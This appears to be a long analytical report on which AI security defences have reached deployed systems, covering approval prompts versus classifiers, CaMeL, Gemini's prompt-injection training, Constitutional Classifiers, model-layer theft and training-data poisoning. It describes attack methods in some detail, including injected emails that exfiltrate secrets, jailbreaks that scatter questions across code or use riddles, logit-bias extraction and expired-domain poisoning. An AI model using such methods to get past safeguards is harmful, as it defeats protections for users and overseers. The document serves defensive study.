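Wang and colleagues treat the popularity of human approval as evidence that it works better than automation. Companies might also have chosen it because it is easy to build and leaves the decision with the customer. Anthropic tested the question more directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and replacing one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

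The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so adding human approval to the classifier would have helped very little. As the testers tired, the share of commands they stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

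Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because customers prefer fewer interruptions. The testers worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and developers may take more care with their own code. But the gap is large enough that it would probably remain after some correction for both problems.

The study measured how people handle one prompt among dozens, not how they handle a decision that gets their full attention. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans it proposes. Users may reject a plan only because they want something different, but the rejections suggest that they read the plans. Anthropic still advises customers to review risky changes to live systems themselves. Human approval seems most useful for a few important decisions. Wang and colleagues similarly propose asking people only about high-risk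 actions.

### CaMeL, a defence with guarantees

A classifier can always make a mistake. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), instead aims for security that a designer can prove. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill that has arrived by email:

1. A model turns the user's request into a program: find the bill, extract the amount and the account number, and make the payment. It does this before the agent reads any email.
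2. The program runs, and the email supplies the two values. If the email also says to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no such step.
3. Before each tool call, software checks a set of permissions, called capabilities. CaMeL refuses by default anything that has no label.

The third step is necessary because a forged bill can supply the attacker's account number without adding an instruction, and a program with a fixed plan would pay that account. A permission check can restrict payments to known accounts, but the forgery still works if the user allows payments to any account named in a bill. CaMeL guarantees that the agent follows the rules, but its owner still has to choose good ones.

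Wang and colleagues report that CaMeL achieved provable security on 77% of the tasks in its evaluation. Undefended agents also fail some tasks, so the remaining 23% doesn't measure how much usefulness the agent lost. That loss depends heavily on the work, and it was large in the tests by Li and colleagues, whose tasks nobody could fully plan in advance.

None of the 21 production systems in the inventory uses CaMeL. Wang and colleagues doubt that the effort of labelling explains this, because companies have ignored even the designs that need little labelling, including CaMeL. They suggest that users find it natural to judge an action but not to think of data sources as trusted or untrusted. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it seems odd because developers could set up the mechanism without involving users.

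The results on unplanned tasks suggest a simpler reason. Many of the 21 systems are coding agents, which must read code and error messages to work out what to do next. A coding agent that had to commit to a plan before starting couldn't do much of the work customers buy it for. A company with more predictable work could use CaMeL internally without announcing it, so CaMeL's absence from 21 well-known products doesn't show that nobody has deployed it.

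### What makes a defence usable

In a post about its automated code reviewer, OpenAI warned that a system that is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome will be bypassed." The company let the reviewer miss slightly more problems so that it would raise fewer false alarms. Users of coding agents do bypass inconvenient protection. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost anything. Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off.

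False alarms are often the largest burden because attacks are rare. In an invented example, a service receives 10 million inputs a day, 100 of them hostile, and its filter detects 95% of attacks. If an analyst spends five minutes on each alert and works eight hours a day, the workload depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Analysts needed |
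|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100,000 | 95 | 0.1% | About 1,040 |
| 0.1% | About 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% | About 105 |
| 0.01% | About 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% | About 11 |
| 0.001% | About 100 | 95 | 49% | About 2 |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the filter would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day on this service, more than any security team could review. Blocking the flagged inputs automatically would save the analysts' time but turn away that many legitimate requests. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would remove 90,000 false alarms a day, while a perfect detection rate would add only five true ones.

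The tolerable false-alarm rate depends on what happens after an alarm. At 0.4%, the rate for Claude Code's classifier, the service above would produce about 40,000 false alarms a day. But in Claude Code, a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for another way to do the task, and a person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Researchers could make a defence more usable by giving it an easy way to recover from mistakes, even if they can't lower its error rate.

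A check may run thousands of times a day, so delay and cost matter, and the two-stage design limits both. If the reasoning check costs 20 times as much as the quick one (again an invented number), running it on every harmless action costs 20 units per action. Running the quick check on every action and the reasoning check only on the 8.5% it flags costs an average of 1 + 0.085 × 20 = 2.7 units. By Anthropic's figures, the second stage clears about 95% of the quick check's false alarms but also releases roughly one in nine of the dangerous actions the quick check caught.

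A usable defence should also work without retraining the model. Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can change the classifier's rules by editing text. The ten-step version of adversarial training described earlier takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, and Raff and colleagues estimate that adversarial training takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much. A team that updates its model every quarter would have to repeat this training each time. Most customers of a commercial language model can't retrain it this way.

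Somebody must also have the authority to set the rules. In Codex, a company's policy takes precedence over an employee's, and administrators of Claude Code can fix the default mode or switch auto mode off. These controls help only if the company has decided who is responsible, and some organisations in Zeltser's survey had not done so.

When an attack gets through, responders need to know what the agent tried to do and why the reviewer allowed it. By default, Codex saves transcripts of its reviews in a folder in the user's home directory. A developer can use them to adjust the rules, but a central security team would have to collect them from every computer, preferably before an intruder could delete them.

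### Securing the system before the model

Most of these protections leave the model as it is and restrict what surrounds it. Raff and colleagues think that most companies should start there, and they use a simple cost model to explain why. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and k the cost of a successful attack relative to an ordinary mistake. Rearranging their equation shows that the robust model is worth having only if

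z < kpA / (1 − p + kp)

This leaves out the extra cost of training. When k = 1, the condition is z < pA. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate.

Attacks are usually much rarer than that. In the example with 100 attacks among 10 million inputs, a robust model could give up less than 0.001 percentage points of accuracy. If each successful attack did 1,000 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the model could give up about 0.94 points. So the case for a robust model depends mainly on how much damage an attack can do.

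Raff and colleagues list cheaper ways to reduce the risk. A company can require an account or a payment card before anyone uses the model, which makes repeated attacks harder. It can update the model regularly so that old attacks stop working, and check a random sample of decisions by hand. It can also sign its training data cryptographically so that later tampering can be detected.

Raff and colleagues give the example of a fraud against a Chinese government tax office that checked identities by facial recognition. Criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to impersonate people and obtained $77 million through false invoices. A more robust face-recognition model might have helped, but Raff and colleagues would rather have people register in person and receive a cryptographic key. Even a perfect imitation of someone's face would then be useless without the key.

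Raff and colleagues do, however, consider a robust model one of the few real options for Cylance, an anti-virus product. Researchers took the product apart, found text that it associated with harmless programs, and added that text to malware, which Cylance then classified as safe. Restricting access wouldn't have worked, because Cylance sold the software to home users. Raff and colleagues also recommend robustness for governments, companies that supply models to others, and targets valuable enough to attract persistent attackers. As ordinary security improves, they expect attacks on models to become the easiest route for more attackers.

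The general argument is convincing for many classifiers, but it is less certain that it covers most applications. Raff and colleagues used their own judgement to set the likelihood and cost of each type of attack. Their eight case studies come from a public collection and well-known papers, so they are not a representative sample of the systems companies run.

None of the eight involves a model that takes actions, and the advice is harder to apply to one that does. Limits on the surrounding system still help a great deal. An agent without network access can't send secrets to a stranger, whatever it reads. But a company can't remove the permissions the agent needs for its job. An email assistant, for example, has to read messages from strangers and send replies. Requiring an account doesn't help either, because the attacker, as in EchoLeak, is not a user.

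The owner must then rely on a model to tell a reasonable reply from a harmful one. A second model as reviewer adds an obstacle for attackers, but it can also make mistakes, so robustness matters again.

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs suggests how much an agent's model can matter. The testers ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded when Codex had full access and 5.83% when its reviewer was on. Against three Claude models, an average of 0.09% succeeded with permission checks off, and none with auto mode on. The reviewer cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two thirds, but attacks still succeeded more often than they did against the Claude models without permission checks.

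Anthropic paid for the comparison, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before the results appeared. The testers had also prepared the attacks in advance against an older Claude model, so an attacker who adapted to each target might do better against all of them. The scenarios still show why an agent's owner can't rely entirely on the surrounding system for robustness. The agent had to read web pages and act on what it found, and in the unguarded runs the model's own judgement was the only protection against hostile pages.

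## Research that did reach deployed systems

The panda paper of 2014 proposed adversarial training as a defense against the attack it described. About ten years later, Google used a version of this idea in its language model Gemini 2.5. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the company's account.

### Adversarial training in Gemini

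All 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind. In their tests, a user's conversation with an assistant contains a secret, such as the user's passport number. The user then asks the assistant to summarize an email or calendar invitation in which an attacker has written an instruction to send the secret elsewhere. The attacker doesn't know the secret or the conversation, so the same text has to work on many users.

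The strongest attack, TAP, came from jailbreak research and searches for hostile texts in much the same way as the attacks by Nasr and colleagues. Shi and colleagues had to change how it scored the texts, because a jailbreak can partly succeed, while an attempt to extract a secret either works or fails. Against Gemini 2.0 with no defence, TAP succeeded nearly 100% of the time in almost every setting. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce.

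The team then tried eight defences, most of them from published work. Three of the four that changed the prompt helped only marginally, even against attacks prepared without knowledge of them. A filter for unusual-looking text, set to a false-positive rate of 1%, still let the best attack succeed more than 90% of the time. A plain warning worked much better. It came after the untrusted text and told the model not to reveal private information. But users sometimes want an assistant to share private information, so the warning would be hard to use in a product. Google used it to make training data instead:

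1. The team generated conversations with many different tools and secrets.
2. It attacked the model in these conversations and collected thousands of texts that worked.
3. It ran the model again with the warning, discarded any answers that still obeyed the attacker, and trained Gemini on the rest. Further training rewarded the model for resisting attacks.

The results for a passport number were as follows.

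| Tool | Attack | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that the attack success rate fell by an average of about 47%, meaning 47 percentage points, from 89.4% to 42.1%. Gemini 2.5 therefore stopped slightly more than half of the attacks that had worked before. The best attack remained almost as effective on the calendar tool, which was absent from the training data. The two models also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training. The team thinks Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it easier to attack with natural language, which would mean the training helped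 more than the comparison suggests.

A fixed set of attacks again made the newer model look more secure than it was. Attacks written for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate on the calendar task from 94.6% to 6.2%, though the rate was already down to 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 with the warning. All these figures come from Google and don't account for the other safeguards in its products.

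Microsoft's spotlighting is harder to count as a success. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes three ways to show a model which text came from outside: putting delimiters around it, marking it throughout, or encoding it. The paper reports large reductions in attack success and recommends the technique for real applications, but this doesn't establish that Microsoft's products use it. In later tests, spotlighting was one of the three defences that helped Gemini 2.0 only marginally, and Nasr and colleagues broke it almost every time on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

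### A classifier that became cheaper

Anthropic took about four months to turn a research paper into a product. The paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025), describes separate models that check users' messages to Claude and Claude's replies, and block text that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To train them, Anthropic writes a constitution, which lists permitted and forbidden topics in plain English, and a language model generates examples of both. The classifier for Claude's replies scores the text as Claude produces it, so it can stop a reply partway through.

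In automated tests, Claude refused 14% of jailbreak attempts without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model released under the company's stricter safety standard. Anthropic said the release included the classifiers, although it had not yet determined whether the model was dangerous enough for its own policy to require them. It also exempts some users from the blocking. These are the company's statements, but outsiders have at least tested the system by attacking it. The acknowledgements in the follow-up paper thank British and American government institutes for testing versions of it.

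That paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), begins by describing two ways attackers got around the original classifiers. They scattered a forbidden question across several functions in a piece of code and asked Claude to reassemble it. They also had Claude answer in riddles or code words, which looked harmless to a classifier that read only Claude's output. Anthropic's researchers responded with a single classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. It used 50% more compute than the original pair, so they then looked for ways to reduce that.

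First, they put a smaller classifier in front, which passed on about 10% of traffic to the larger one. Next, they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe, which reuses numbers that Claude computes anyway while writing:

p = σ(w · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of Claude's internal activations at a given word, w and b are learned weights, and σ converts the result into a probability that the exchange is harmful. On an example model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of one), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. Researchers had described linear probes by 2016, so this idea also took about ten years to reach a deployed system.

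| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Attempts to break it | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

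The cost saving is large, and the figures are consistent. If the original classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, close to the 1% Anthropic gives in its announcement.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. The 87% drop reported in the announcement, from 0.38% to 0.05%, uses a starting figure from the 2025 paper, which tested other classifiers on earlier traffic. The drop from the first row of the table is about 32%, and the final system refuses more queries than the two systems before it. The announcement also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues count all refused queries, some of which may have been dangerous.

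The evidence for better security is weaker still, because red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system were as easy to break as the first, 198,000 attempts should have produced about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities. Assuming attempts are independent, the chance of finding one or none would be 12%. The company also changed the questions and the bounty payments between tests.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the final system's refusals on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a "shadow deployment", which usually means that a system judges real traffic without acting on its judgements. The announcement calls it deployment. The label "production-grade" also leaves unclear whether the final system was fully deployed, because the conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses it for a system with the two-stage design's figures, while the full paper uses it for the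 one with the probe. The evidence of adoption is therefore clearer for the original system, which needs more compute, than for its successor.

False alarms also remained a problem for customers. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced an update after which biology questions switched users to a weaker model about 85% less often in the company's tests. The affected questions included everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. A refusal rate that is low across all traffic can still be high for someone who mostly asks about biology.

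### Stealing one layer of a commercial model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) described an attack that recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through the interface that paying customers used.

A language model summarises the text so far in a list of h numbers, g. Its last layer, W, turns these into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

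z = W · g

The vocabulary is much larger than the model's width, h, so the scores are highly redundant. If h were 2, the third list of scores an attacker collected would be a combination of the first two, however many tokens the lists covered. For a real model, the attacker collects lists until each new one is a combination of earlier ones. The number of independent lists is h, and the same data reveals the matrix W up to a change of coordinates.

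OpenAI's interface did not show all the scores. It gave log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, but also let customers add a bias B to the scores of tokens they chose. The attacker could push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a reference token R. If y is the log-probability that the interface returns, the hidden score of token i relative to R is

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Each query reveals four scores. To find a width of 1,024, the attacker needs slightly more than 1,024 lists, each with slightly more than 1,024 scores. At four scores per query, that takes at least 262,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues used fewer than 2 million on ada, for about $1. Extracting the whole last layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. They also found the width of two GPT-3.5 models but did not extract their last layers, which they estimated would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

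OpenAI gave permission beforehand and confirmed that the widths were right. The researchers also told every other service they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so the account of these changes comes partly from the companies that made them. The paper doesn't date the changes but says mitigations were in place before publication. The team tested models available on 1 January 2024 and published in March, which suggests that the companies responded within months.

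The paper lists possible fixes without saying which ones the companies chose. One is to stop customers from using the bias and seeing log-probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Extracting ada's last layer would then cost $40 instead of $4, which would hardly deter a competitor, though larger models would cost much more. The paper reports no test of the attack against the changed interfaces.

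Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical harm from losing this one layer and knew of no obvious way to extend the attack to the rest of the model, but the companies still acted. Although a security team that ranks problems by expected loss might put this one near the bottom, a small risk can be worth fixing if the fix is a change to a few settings.

### Poisoned images and expired websites

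Many poisoning papers assume that the attacker can alter training data but don't explain how. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do so.

Some image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, because the images take up too much space or belong to other people. Anyone who wants to train a model downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and an attacker can buy them and put different images there. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, would have cost at most $60 a year.

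In a local test, the researchers replaced a far smaller share, 1,000 images or 0.00025% of the dataset, and made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They picked images with suitable captions from domains that cost $1,000 in total. By comparison, most of the poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues examined altered at least 10% of the data. To check that people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought a few expired domains and watched the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, but found no evidence that anyone had done it.

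The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the image changes. The dataset's maintainer publishes the hashes, and the download program discards images that don't match. Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of ten datasets. Two of the datasets already had hashes, and six of the other eight added them. All six came from Google, where most of the researchers worked, or LAION, a non-profit group. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they saw.

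Publishing hashes is easy, but enforcing them can shrink a dataset considerably. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched their hashes. Most of the others had changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing, but a strict check would discard them all, losing 62% of the images still online. A team short of data may prefer to take the risk, especially since nobody has reported a real attack of this kind. The paper doesn't measure how many people use the check.

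Wikipedia publishes regular copies of its articles for others to download. The copying program goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can vandalise a page just before the program reaches it. Editors may undo the change within minutes, but it stays in the copy. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles if there were no limits on how fast one person can edit. Wikipedia could copy the articles in random order, or wait a day and include editors' corrections. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the copying.

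### Why some findings led to changes

This research may have reached deployed systems because it concerned a real product, its authors worked at the company, the fix took little time or money, or someone able to act heard about it. The cases above allow a rough comparison of these explanations.

| Finding | Authors at the organisation | Cost of the fix | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection in Gemini | All | Extra training, price unknown | Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist it |
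| Jailbreaks of Claude | Nearly all | At first, 23.7% more computing | Anthropic deployed classifiers |
| Theft of a model's last layer | Some | Restrictions on a few features | OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces |
| Poisoning of Google's image datasets | Most | Low to publish, high to use | Google added hashes |
| Poisoning of LAION's image datasets | None | Low to publish, high to use | LAION added hashes |
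| Poisoning of Wikipedia's copies | None | A new order or a delay | No change |

Every row concerns a real system whose owner knew about the problem, so those two facts can't explain why Wikipedia differs from the rest. They may still be necessary for a fix, because a company can't patch a flaw that exists only in a benchmark and is unlikely to fix one it hasn't heard of.

Having authors inside the organisation probably helps, because they can test the real system and argue for a change in person. But it isn't necessary, since LAION acted without any, and it doesn't guarantee adoption. Several of CaMeL's authors worked at Google, yet Wang and colleagues found CaMeL in none of the 21 products they examined.

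The amount of computation a defense needs explains less about its adoption than one might expect. Anthropic accepted a large increase in computation for the first classifiers because it feared a catastrophic misuse and had a policy that might soon require protection. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes when Carlini and colleagues examined them. Checking the hashes takes almost no computing time, but only one of the six most popular download programs for each dataset did so.

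That last example suggests a fifth explanation, the number of parties that have to act. OpenAI can restrict a feature for all its customers at once. The hashes for PubFig were useless until the developers of many separate programs decided to check them, and img2dataset solved much of this problem for newer datasets because most people used the same tool. This would also help explain why a model provider's customers rarely install academic defences, while the provider can add one for everyone. I formed this explanation after seeing these cases, so they can't be used to test it.

 

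Looking only at research that companies adopted can't show why they adopted it. Suppose companies adopted 50 findings, 40 of which had an author at the adopting company. To judge whether having an author there helped, we would also need to know how many of the findings that companies ignored had an author at the company.

| Ignored findings with an author at the company | Adoption rate with such an author | Adoption rate without one |
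|---|---|---|
| 800 of 1,000 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 29% | 1.1% |

Both rows have the same 50 successes, but working at the company makes no difference to the chance of adoption in the first row and multiplies it by about 26 in the second. Even the second row wouldn't prove that the author's job caused the adoption, since companies may assign their researchers to problems they already plan to fix. Companies also choose which projects to publish, and they have little reason to describe a defence they built and abandoned. A better study would follow every finding that researchers reported to a group of companies in a given year, including those that were never adopted.

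### Disclosure and bug bounties

In coordinated disclosure, researchers tell a system's owner about a flaw and allow time for a fix before publishing. The stolen layer and image dataset cases are the best evidence here that this works for machine learning, because the changes followed direct contact and matched the researchers' advice. Publication alone did less, as three large image datasets released after the poisoning paper still came without hashes. Their creators had received no private warning because the datasets did not exist when the researchers contacted maintainers.

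Disclosure works best when somebody is responsible for the flaw and can remove it. OpenAI could restrict its interface, but no company can patch prompt injection out of all language models. Disclosure also affects what researchers study and publish. Carlini and colleagues attacked OpenAI's models because those were the only commercial ones for which they could get advance permission, and OpenAI asked them to withhold the widths of the GPT-3.5 models. The flaw would not have stayed secret for long, because another group discovered it at about the same time.

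Anthropic tested the first Constitutional Classifiers with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. It invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early version, which refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. None found a universal jailbreak. One report looked like a success, but the cause was a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier was triggered. This flaw was in the surrounding system, so a benchmark test of the classifier alone would have missed it.

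Later testing was more productive, exposing attacks that used riddles and scattered questions and leading Anthropic to redesign the classifiers. Four methods got the model to answer all the test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and their inventors reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. An unclaimed bounty therefore does not prove that a system is secure.

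### Catalogues, standards and law

Shared catalogues are meant to reach people who will never receive a private warning. MITRE ATLAS, maintained by a US non-profit, lists the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, along with case studies. Many security teams already know its format from a catalogue of conventional attacks. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues at NIST defines attacks and defences in more academic terms. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes a list of the ten main risks in language-model applications, with prompt injection first in the 2025 edition.

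These catalogues could reduce the lack of awareness that Mink and colleagues found, and they can give security and modelling teams a shared vocabulary, but they can't provide the time, authority or tools to act. None of the changes described above followed from a catalogue entry, as far as the researchers' accounts show. That is weak evidence against catalogues, because their effects would mostly appear in companies that don't publish papers. Measuring those effects would require comparing what similar teams test or repair with and without catalogues.

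Law can make organisations act when they otherwise would not. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Many systems used in hiring are high-risk, so an employer's résumé screener may have to deal with the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues counted. Many spam filters and general-purpose coding assistants are not classed as high-risk.

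The article doesn't set a minimum robust accuracy or prescribe a particular defence. This allows the cheaper protections that Raff and colleagues recommend, but it also lets a company do very little and call it appropriate. Technical standards and regulators' decisions will have to narrow that range.

There is no record of compliance yet. The duties were to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.
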